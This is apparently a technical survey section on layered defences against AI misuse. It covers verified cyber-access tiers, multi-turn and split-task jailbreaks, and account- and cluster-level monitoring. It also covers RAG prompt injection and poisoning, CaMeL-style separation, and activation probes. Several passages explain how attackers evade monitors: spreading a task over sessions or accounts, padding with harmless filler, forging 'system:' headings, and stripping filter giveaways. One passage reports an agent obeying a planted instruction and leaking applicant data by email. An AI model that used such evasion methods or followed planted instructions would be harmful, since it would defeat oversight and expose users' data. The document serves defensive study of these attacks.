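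Anthropic tested the arrangement by running Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

| Access | Work it adds | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Code review, patching, sorting alerts | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Malware analysis, investigating incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 | 4 |
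| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A third approved tier, Specialized Access, is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and telecom networks, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government. The model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Red Team Access therefore removed essentially all of the safeguards' effect on these tasks.

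The test shows that the same model treats the same tasks differently depending on the account. It doesn't show how well the programme keeps out impostors, since nobody in the test tried to get access dishonestly. It also can't show how often Defense Access interrupts honest malware analysts, because the challenges were attacks that this tier is supposed to block.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) explains that Daybreak's Blue tier removes some guardrails and its Red tier provides models specialised for cyber work.

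Verified accounts are attractive targets for theft. Axios reports that some of the attackers Talos studied appeared to be using compromised company accounts and access tokens. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, organisations with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

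Verification also reveals more about the user than about the target, so a genuine penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired them. Behavioural monitoring is therefore the natural backup for access control. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, while Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Where an agent does the testing, the defender could also list the permitted hosts in the agent's network settings. The honest bug bounty researcher kept such a list in a file for the model to read, but a network rule would apply even if the model ignored the file.

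Anthropic's programme covers only security. A similar programme for biology would be harder to organise, because the owner of a server can consent to an attack on it but nobody can consent for everyone a pathogen might infect. Verified access for biologists would probably have to depend on their institution and its safety controls, and some answers might have to stay blocked for everyone.

### What refusals cost honest professionals

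Suppose 1,000 people ask for help testing an exploit on a system they say they own, and 20 of them are lying. A safeguard that receives only the text can refuse them all, which turns away 980 honest people, or help them all, which assists 20 attackers. Now suppose 700 of the honest users have verified accounts and one attacker has stolen a verified account. Helping only verified accounts is a large improvement because it assists just one attacker, but it still turns away 280 honest users.

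They are unlikely to be a random selection. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get the tier meant for penetration testing. The company may also reject applicants because of the legal environment they work in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It aims to reply within seven business days, which is reasonable for planned work but too slow for someone who has just discovered a break-in and needs to analyse the malware. Organisations that may face such emergencies would benefit from applying beforehand.

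Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models have to support people who do this work for a living. His colleague Bianco (2026) argues in *Sorry, I can’t help with that* that defenders need to be able to customise guardrails to keep their advantage over attackers. Cost can also be a barrier. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

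Attackers can respond to a refusal by switching models. One user in the Talos logs spent a long time trying to persuade a guarded model to find flaws in Telegram apps, then moved to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. In such cases, the attacker loses only the difference in ability between the two models. For routine tasks that an uncensored model does well, strict blocking mostly inconveniences honest users. It is easier to justify for the most advanced work, which only the guarded model can do.

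## Which layer should catch attacks spread over many messages, sessions or accounts?

Some attackers in the Talos logs split their work so that no single request looked harmful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes an extreme case, in which a toolkit called Hephaestus ran attacks unattended. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. A classifier that checks each exchange alone has little to detect here, so behavioural monitoring has to be the primary layer. How much history it needs depends on how widely the attacker has spread the evidence.

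A user who escalates gradually, as in Crescendo, eventually makes a forbidden request, whereas a user who splits up a forbidden task asks only for parts that each look harmless. The user may request all the parts in one conversation or spread them over many sessions or accounts.

| Attack | History the detector needs | Primary layer | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | The current conversation, including the model's answers | Whole-conversation classifier or running risk score | Exchange classifier on the latest answer |
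| Task split within one conversation | The whole conversation, including an agent's actions | Sequential monitor | Account-level monitoring |
| Task split over one account's sessions | The account's most suspicious requests, over weeks or months | Account-level monitoring | Clustering across accounts |
| Task split over several accounts | Similar requests from all accounts | Clustering across accounts | Identity checks before risky work |

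The exchange classifier is a good backup against escalation, because the last answer is usually harmful in itself, but a poor one against split tasks, because the user can combine the parts elsewhere.

"Cross-session" can also describe attacks that write to an agent's long-term memory and take effect in a later session, as in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026). These attacks depend on the source of the text, not on a pattern of requests.

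### Why judging messages singly fails

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally. Let *g* be a risk score for one exchange alone and *G* a score that also uses the earlier exchanges. A harmful conversation shows "conversational risk accumulation" if

max *g* < τ but max *G* ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the two alarm thresholds. No exchange looks bad enough by itself, but at least one does in the light of what came before.

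Lowering τ is a poor remedy because false alarms add up over messages, just as they do over layers. If each harmless message has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has about a 33% chance of triggering at least one.

Polite or indirect wording lowers the scores further. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors on 344 requests that a model answered only when the user asked softly. Each monitor missed between 153 and 321 of them. Training one monitor, Qwen3Guard, on blunt and soft wordings of the same requests raised its catch rate on requests the model answers from 24% to 98%. Better training can therefore fix some low scores, but not those of messages that are harmless by themselves.

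*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector on each user message alone, then on each message together with the user's earlier ones. A conversation counted as flagged if any message in it raised an alarm. Based on the published percentages, adding history reduced missed attacks from 9 to 6 out of 142 harmful conversations, and false alarms from 42 to 18 out of 82 harmless ones. Most of the benefit was therefore in fewer false alarms. The detector still flagged 22% of harmless conversations, which is far too many for a safeguard that blocks.

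History doesn't guarantee success either: in the tests by Wang and colleagues, X-Teaming beat even the guardrails that received the whole conversation.

### Adding up weak evidence

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that averaging message scores can't account for persistence. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after two messages and still 0.5 after twenty. Giving later messages more weight doesn't change this.

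A running sum does reward persistence. The statistical version is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and a simple form is:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + score − 0.1)

If an attacker sends five messages that each score 0.3, and the threshold for a single message is 0.5, a classifier that judges each message separately flags none of them. A running sum can catch the attack by subtracting 0.1 from each score before adding it, without letting the total fall below zero. The total goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and passes an alarm level of 0.7 at the fourth message. In a harmless conversation where each message scores 0.05, the total stays at zero because each score is smaller than the amount subtracted.

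The two constants, the amount subtracted and the alarm level, determine how soon the alarm goes off and for which users. The last column of this table adds a thriller writer whose messages score 0.3, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.3.

| Subtracted per message | Alarm level | Attack (0.3 each) | Harmless (0.05 each) | Thriller writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 4th message | Never | No alarm (highest sum 0.60) |
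| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3rd message | Never | 5th message |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 7th message, if the attack lasts that long | Never | No alarm (highest sum 0.20) |
| 0.03 | 0.7 | 3rd message | 35th message | 5th message |

Lowering the alarm level catches the attack one message sooner but also stops the writer. Subtracting more from each message's score protects the writer, but a five-message attack can then finish. Subtracting less than the score of a typical harmless message is worse, because every conversation triggers the alarm if it goes on long enough.

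*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off. It converts each score *r* to log-odds, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), and subtracts the average for harmless conversations, so the constant comes from data. The full system raised the alarm an average of 1.11 messages before the model gave a harmful answer and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without the running sum, it raised the alarm 1.49 messages ahead but flagged 13.8%. Five guardrails that judged each turn separately raised the alarm after the harmful answer, on average. *SafeDream*'s scores come from the protected model's hidden states, so a text-only monitor might do less well, but the running sum works with any score.

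Corll's own remedy adds together the highest score so far, 0.45 times the share of messages that look suspicious, and a bonus for variety in the tactics. It needs no language model, because the scores come from lists of suspicious phrases. On a test set of 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, it caught 90.8% of the attacks with 1.2% false positives. However, Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in the same categories that the phrase lists cover. On two other collections, one of them made up of gradual-escalation attacks, the method caught nothing. The messages contained no listed phrases, so they all scored zero, and combining the scores differently would not have helped.

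In the same study, raising the multiplier from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%, while false positives rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Many attacks had a highest score of 0.3 and suspicious wording throughout, so the change raised their total from 0.675 to 0.7, exactly the alarm level. This jump reflects how the test attacks were built more than any general rule, so defenders should set the constant using their own traffic.

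The quality of the individual scores therefore matters a lot. *THRD* (2026) has a language model score each request from 1 to 5, then combines the scores over time. One version of the model's instructions requires it to consider a harmless and a harmful reading before scoring, and to give the lower score unless the structure of the request supports the harmful reading.

### Reading the whole conversation

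The alternative is to give a classifier the entire transcript. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) distinguishes between classifying a finished conversation and scoring it after every turn, raising an alarm once the score passes a threshold. Only scoring after every turn can stop an attack in progress. The paper also warns that some datasets label every attempted jailbreak as positive and others only the successful ones, so detection rates measured on them aren't comparable.

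Whole-conversation classifiers can do very well in tests. Mishra and colleagues compared two of them with their own session scorer, which tracks changes of topic, accumulated sensitive details and the model's growing tendency to comply. They report AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard, a small general-purpose guard model, scored 0.997, the session scorer 0.919 and Llama Guard 3 0.695. The session scorer's result is respectable given that it was trained only on synthetic conversations.

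These figures may overstate how well all three work. The attacks came from one collection and the harmless conversations from another, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising which collection a conversation came from. Mishra and colleagues found a simpler flaw in the first collection, CoSafe. Every gradual attack in it had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so counting messages separated them perfectly. They matched the lengths before running their own comparison.

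Rereading the transcript after every exchange also takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 50 exchanges of 200 tokens each, checking each exchange once means processing 10,000 tokens, while rereading everything each time means processing 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 255,000. A classifier can avoid some of this by reusing its earlier computation, and a defender can avoid more by keeping a running total of scores and sending the transcript to the larger classifier only when the total starts to climb.

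### Sequential monitors for split tasks

A split task may never become openly harmful in the user's messages, but an agent carrying it out eventually has to act. A sequential monitor scores the agent's run so far at each step. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested several of these monitors on 582 harmful and 583 harmless runs, with the harmful tasks split into between three and thirteen requests.

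They also measured when each monitor first flagged a run. In one run, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and posts the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The researchers call the stretch from the first harmful commitment to the final act the harm window, which here runs from message 25 to message 68. The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, with at most 10% of harmless runs flagged.

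| What the monitor receives and rates | Harmful runs flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole run, rated for the overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole run, rated for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked out by one model and rated by another | 93% | 50% |

Access to the history helped the monitors, as expected. Their timing was much worse than their detection rates suggest, mostly because they flagged runs too early, often over preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, which may be enough for a defender who cares only about prevention. But it gives a human reviewer little evidence, and a monitor that flags preparation for an attack is likely to flag honest preparation too. With most of the underlying models, the monitors that rated actions also flagged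 28–48% of runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds for the last column on the test data. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the Gemma monitors' figures in that column were about 12 percentage points lower on average.

### Following an account

When the parts arrive in separate sessions, the defender has to link them through the account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a weak model on the attacker's own computer splits a forbidden biology question into harmless-looking ones, sends those to a strong guarded model, and assembles the answers. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the 50 test questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised the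 score to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of that, but the Crescendo attack scored only 13%.

Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished the harmful parts from parts of permitted biology questions, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then tried judging users instead of prompts. The simplest method gives a classifier the account's most recent requests, up to about 100. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless questions that the classifier no longer sees the revealing ones. Harmless messages also defeat the running sum described above. If one message adds 0.2, four harmless messages that each subtract 0.05 return the sum to its earlier value.

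The better method keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from the account's history, however old they are. Filler scores low, so it doesn't displace them. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the fine-tuned Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Filler still raised the false positive rate considerably. Busy accounts are probably also harder to judge fairly, because the 30 most suspicious requests out of 400 will look worse than the 30 most suspicious out of 40, even if the user is honest. A fair threshold would have to depend on how much the account is used.

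### Linking accounts by what they ask

An attacker with several accounts leaves no shared name to follow, but the requests may still resemble each other. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for this resemblance as requests arrive:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the most similar group of earlier requests from any account. If no group is close enough, it starts a new one.
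3. If the request scores high, or its group has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to allow the new request.

Comparing each request with groups instead of every earlier request keeps the system fast, with almost no extra delay for about 99% of traffic.

For the test, one model planned a hacking task and gave small pieces of it, described as ordinary engineering, to other agents that posed as separate users. The planner couldn't solve any of the tasks alone but solved 37–40% of them this way. The researchers hid these attacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive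 rate. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% and the ordinary monitor caught 75%.

The improvement is real but modest, and the researchers say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A large service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack. A refusal rate of 1.47% is also about four times the 0.38% that limited the use of Anthropic's first classifiers, so for now the method suits choosing what to investigate better than refusing requests.

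Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months. Renaming files and changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups, so the researchers compared each request with several nearby groups. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try many variants and reuse them under new accounts. Clustering could therefore also back up the defences against the attacks in earlier sections, provided that the attacker needs several attempts.

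### What to do with a flag

When attacks are rare, most flags are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agent runs are attacks, and a monitor catches 94% of them while flagging 10% of the rest. It produces 94 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. The service shouldn't suspend every flagged account, and people can't carefully review 10,000 runs. A larger model should therefore read the flagged history first and send human reviewers only the strongest cases, with the relevant requests side by side. Until a reviewer decides, the service can use milder measures such as a warning or stricter classifiers for that account. Suspension makes more sense for a repeated pattern than for one bad conversation, especially when suspending a company's account would cut off honest colleagues.

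Such monitoring has uncovered real campaigns. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues summarise a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets worldwide. Software outside the model split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work, such as mapping a system or checking that credentials were valid. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite a similar report of people using language models at each stage of fraudulent job applications. Threat reports describe only detected campaigns, so they can't show what share monitoring catches.

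In the Anthropic case, the company recognised the pattern after the attackers had used the model. Account-level monitoring therefore mainly limits how long a campaign lasts, and suspending an account only helps if the attacker can't easily open another.

Linking sessions also requires storing them, so a provider that must delete prompts after a few days under a contract or privacy law can't connect a request with one from last month. Keeping only the suspicious requests reduces how much is stored, but those are often the most private ones, such as questions about drugs or illness. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance and treat false positives as an ethical question, since each one can expose an innocent person's conversation to a reviewer.

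An attacker can also divide the parts among several providers, so that each has only a fragment of the pattern. In the biology attack, the attacker already did the splitting and final assembly on their own machine, where no provider could monitor them. Providers could work together to identify suspicious accounts, but they would have to share records of what their customers asked.

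## Which layer should catch instructions planted in retrieved documents?

Monitoring user accounts doesn't help against prompt injection, because the user is the victim. If a supplier's web page contains an instruction to email the company's customer list to a stranger, the defender needs to know which words came from the page, but many systems lose that record before the text reaches the model.

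### How a document reaches the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. It has four steps:

1. Indexing: the system cuts documents into passages, converts each passage into an embedding and stores it.
2. Retrieval: the system converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the passages closest to it, often five.
3. Joining: the system pastes the passages and the question into one prompt.
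4. Generation: the model reads the prompt and writes an answer or, if it is running as an agent, calls a tool.

The index can store who supplied each passage, but after the joining step the model receives one run of text. The system can label the passages as retrieved material, but the label is also text, so an attacker can write a false one. For example, one rule in Akinrele and Gowda's detector checks for text that imitates a "system:" or "developer:" heading. They also cite the BIPIA benchmark, whose developers found that models have trouble telling information from instructions and often don't recognise that they should ignore instructions in outside material.

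### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Pramod and colleagues distinguish injections that give an agent a different task from injections that keep the task but feed the agent false content. A detector can look for the command in a planted instruction such as "Email the customer list to this address", but a planted falsehood such as "The supplier's bank details changed in March" contains no command to find.

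*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five false passages per target question and succeeds over 90% of the time, and later attacks that need only one passage. Some attackers present the false answer as a correction, with phrases such as "the latest data confirms". Genuine corrections use the same phrases, so a defence layer can't reliably tell the two apart unless it also receives the passage's source or independent evidence about the facts.

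*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) describes a harder case, in which the planted passage produces the wrong answer only when the model combines it with a genuine one. A filter that judges each passage separately has only part of the evidence.

### Why a prompt classifier should not be the primary layer

An input classifier that checks the user's message before retrieval never receives the retrieved document. Running it after the document is added to the prompt lets it check the planted instructions, but most such classifiers are trained to detect harmful requests. They can miss a planted command to forward an invoice, which is hostile only because it comes from the document.

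Wang and colleagues ran 203 prompt injection samples through five of the guardrail configurations from their main test, all of which checked prompts. The share of samples that got through ranged from 51.2% to 91.1%, so even the best guardrail missed 104 of them. No sample made a guardrail abandon its classification task, which had been a concern because these guardrails are language models themselves. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the guardrails received each sample directly, without a long document around it.

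Detectors built for injections do better in some conditions. In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda published a comparison of several detectors, trained on 694 prompts from three public collections. They repeated the training on three splits of the data, then tested each detector on held-out prompts and on three collections not used in training. The table gives the average percentage of attacks caught when each detector flags 5% of harmless prompts. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models fine-tuned as classifiers, and LLM Guard is a ready-made injection scanner that the researchers did not retrain.

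| Test set | Word-frequency model | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | 62 | 96 | 94 | 27 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 28 | 58 | 52 | 21 |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 54 | 35 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Large standard injection benchmark | 15 | 31 | 29 | 33 |

Performance depended heavily on the test set. LLM Guard had the best result in the last row, but it caught only one of 339 attacks when the harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks. DeBERTa's 60% is an average with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three training splits, so a defender who trained it once could get a much better or worse detector. The figures are probably too high, because the thresholds come from each test set's own results.

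The last two rows are the most relevant to retrieval, and Akinrele and Gowda advise retrieval systems to give such tests more weight. However, the samples were prompts, not passages from documents. False positives also become more likely with more passages, as they do with more messages. At a 5% false positive rate per passage, a question that needs five clean passages has about a 23% chance of losing at least one.

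The researchers also wrote rules to detect misplaced commands. The rules add 3.6 points to a prompt's score for an attempt to override earlier instructions, 2.8 for a request for an encoded answer, and another 2 if both appear. Adding these rules to RoBERTa raised detection on the large benchmark from 10.0% to 11.8%, with 1% of harmless prompts flagged. The gain is small, but the rules also give a human reviewer a reason for each flag. None of them would match the sentence about the supplier's bank details.

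### Vetting documents before indexing

When indexing a document, the system can still find out who supplied it. It can restrict who may add documents, and it can label each passage with its source. That label has to come from a login or another check outside the document, because an attacker can write anything in an author field. In Kumar and Sahaym's threat model, the attacker controls all of a document's self-declared metadata, so their detector uses none of it.

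*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) isolates a private document collection from public content. It reports that no planted passage was retrieved or affected an answer in any of four datasets. We would expect this if attackers can't write to the private collection, so the result depends on keeping them out. An assistant that searches the open web can't be isolated this way, since its purpose is to read pages by strangers.

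Knowing a passage's source doesn't establish that the passage is true. An attacker may have stolen an employee's login, or a reputable site may have copied a false claim. Kumar and Sahaym exclude well-sourced falsehoods from their study. They also tested a detector that adjusts its threshold based on each source's past trustworthiness, but the source labels in their data identified the planted passages perfectly. They sensibly don't count the result as evidence of detection, because real sources rarely show so reliably which passages were planted.

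Source records can't stop the first wrong answer an attack causes, but they still help prevent later ones, because the defender can use them to find and remove everything else the same contributor added. Kumar and Sahaym also list two systems, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, that trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible.

### Scanning passages at retrieval

A filter can check each retrieved passage before the system joins it to the prompt. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its filters perform within 0.2% of an ordinary RAG system, though it tested them mainly on PoisonedRAG.

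Kumar and Sahaym give a good reason to distrust such results. The PoisonedRAG code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. A filter may learn to detect the copied question, which an attacker can easily leave out. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least 8 used passages built this way, and another 5 used passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false positive rate at the threshold they used.

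To test the effect, the researchers deleted only the copied question. The system still retrieved 93% of the planted passages. RAGuard, which looks for unusual perplexity and unusual similarity to the question, missed 76.3% of planted passages, up from 19.1%. In another test, the researchers padded planted medical passages to a normal length with shuffled words. The first stage of TrustRAG, which removes clusters of very similar passages, then missed 82.7% of them, up from none.

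These filters also removed clean passages. Across four document collections, RAGuard discarded 9.8% of them, TrustRAG's first stage 24.4%, and a filter that looks for contradictions between passages 42.0%. The contradiction filter took 7.3 seconds per question on an ordinary desktop processor. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented most of these filters, so the originals might do better.

In a test of TrustRAG's released code with ten passages to compare, the filter removed 98.0% of planted passages even when they didn't contain a copy of the question. But TrustRAG normally filters only the top five passages. With the copied question, planted passages took all five positions for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter left the model with no passages for 84. Without it, fewer planted passages reached the top five, but about one per question got past the filter, which is enough for some attacks.

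A defender should therefore measure how many clean passages a filter removes as well as how many planted ones. *GuardRAG* (2026) uses both measures. Its filter starts with ten passages instead of the usual five, so more remain after it removes some.

Dahal and Xiong measured how planted passages affect a model's answers by asking the same questions with and without the passages, and with and without each defence. With one planted passage, Llama-3-8B endorsed the attacker's false claim in 35 of 100 answers to questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. With the TrustRAG defence, it endorsed the claim in 11. The usual automatic test, which searches each answer for the false claim, showed no improvement (60 answers both with and without TrustRAG), because an answer that rejects a claim often repeats it.

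The same study found that a defence can also cause false answers, which attack success rates don't show. When the researchers reviewed the HotpotQA answers that had changed under the automatic test, they found that TrustRAG had prevented 16 false answers but caused 6 that the undefended model had not given. Another group of detectors told the system not to answer if the retrieved passages looked suspicious. One intercepted 59 of 60 bad answers when there was one planted passage but none when there were five, probably because a planted passage no longer stands out when all the others are planted too.

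### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to help a model recognise untrusted text. "Spotlighting" marks or encodes the retrieved text to make its origin more obvious. "Sandwich prompting" repeats the user's task after the retrieved text. Developers can also train the model to prioritise instructions from the operator and user over commands in a document. All three rely on the model's learned behaviour, so they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail.

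None of these defences stops planted falsehoods. A model that correctly ignores a document's instructions is still supposed to use its facts, because the system retrieved the document for them. Telling the model to be more sceptical can make the problem worse. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, Llama-3-8B's endorsement of false answers rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on another set of questions. They tested one instruction on a small model from 2024, so the result may not apply to other models, but a warning in the prompt needs testing like any other safeguard.

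### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stronger approach is to choose the agent's actions before any model reads the documents. A design called CaMeL does this with two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary, and the planning model never reads either.

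If the notes contain an order to email a stranger, the order can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks which data each value came from, so a rule can block a tool call that would send private information to someone who isn't allowed to read it. A false statement in the notes can still end up in the summary.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when several agents work together. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. Three agents, all using CaMeL, handled the task: one read the applicant database, a second passed on the summary, and a third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The second agent included the tainted summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent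 both the Slack message and the email.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five models on a benchmark of prompt injections against multi-agent systems. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL individually and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the measured improvement came from the original CaMeL design. The benchmark may understate the benefit of the separate channels, because an attacker who knows that the agents share text can exploit that weakness.

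Multi-CaMeL made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved. Planning in advance suits tasks with predictable steps. It is harder to use when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a software installation guide, because the planning model can't read the guide.

### Limiting tools and checking actions

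An agent that follows a planted instruction can only use the tools it has. An assistant that answers questions about product manuals doesn't need to send email, so removing that tool limits the damage whatever its documents contain. The limits have to apply to the whole system. In the job applicant example, the data leaked even though no single agent could both read the database and send messages.

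An action check is the last chance to prevent harm. It needs the user's request, the proposed action and the source of each detail in that action. In the same example, the check could have detected that the user asked for a Slack message to Julie and that the outside email address came from the database. Without a record of sources, it has only an ordinary email to examine.

The system can block actions that break a fixed rule and hold others until a person approves them. It's best to reserve approval for actions with serious consequences, such as sending data outside the company, making payments or deleting files. A person who has to approve every database search will probably stop reading the requests.

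### Which controls prevent harm

The controls differ in what they achieve against the two kinds of attack:

| Control | Planted instructions | Planted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting who can add documents | Prevents planting by outsiders | Prevents planting by outsiders |
| Recording the source of each passage | Only records, unless another control uses it | Only records, unless another control uses it |
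| Scanning retrieved passages | Limits | Limits, with weak evidence for new attacks |
| Marking text and ranking instructions | Limits | Little or no effect |
| Planning actions before reading documents | Prevents added actions | No effect on false answers |
| Limiting tools | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, but not false answers |
| Checking consequential actions | Prevents the actions it blocks | Prevents an action only if the check has independent facts |

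The general rule for assigning layers initially made a document check the primary layer for retrieval poisoning, with an action check as the backup. For planted instructions in an agent with tools, these results support reversing that order. Passage scanners miss too many attacks at tolerable false positive rates, while separating decisions from data and checking actions doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. An assistant without tools has no actions to check, so the passage scan remains the primary layer there, with an output check for things like unexpected links.

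The best primary layer against planted falsehoods is control over who can add documents, where that's possible, with a passage filter as backup. On the open web, the filter has to be the primary layer despite its weaknesses, so important facts also need confirmation from a source the attacker can't alter. For example, a payment system can stop fraud by comparing a supplier's new bank details with the account on file and phoning the supplier about any difference, even if every retrieved passage contains the same false details.

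## What goes uncaught when no monitor reads the model's hidden states?

The layer assignments so far rely on text, account records and an agent's actions, which most companies can inspect. A hidden-state monitor needs the protected model's activations, which only someone who runs the model can read. Without this monitor, a defender is most exposed to attacks whose meaning becomes clear only as the model works it out, such as a request split into fragments or a harmful goal hidden in a convincing story. A good exchange classifier can still catch many of these attacks, but it does so later and uses much more compute.

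### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text as tokens. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's activations determine which token the model is likely to write next.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

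p(harmful) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here the *x*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is the constant. The total inside the first brackets is called the logit. Suppose a probe used only two activations, 0.5 and −1.2, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The logit would be 1 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 77%. Training leaves the protected model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

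Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that uses every layer and scores the exchange after each token, so the system can stop an answer midway. During training, they averaged the logits of the latest 16 tokens:

smoothed *z*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅)/16

If one token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have −2, the average is −1.4 and the probability is only 20%, even though the first token alone looks almost certainly harmful. Sixteen tokens in a row with a logit of 2 give 88%. A high probability therefore requires consistent evidence across tokens. In live use, the researchers replaced the simple average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

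They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Imagine two chemistry conversations that open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them turns to weapons. An ordinary loss would teach the probe to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each token by how suspicious the probe's score was:

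weight of token *t* = exp(smoothed *z*ₜ) / (sum of exp(smoothed *z*) over all tokens)

For three tokens with smoothed logits of −3, −1 and 3, the weights are about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises any token that the probe scores as dangerous, which is useful because a single false alarm would cut off the answer. The probe did best with both smoothing and weighting, and worst with neither.

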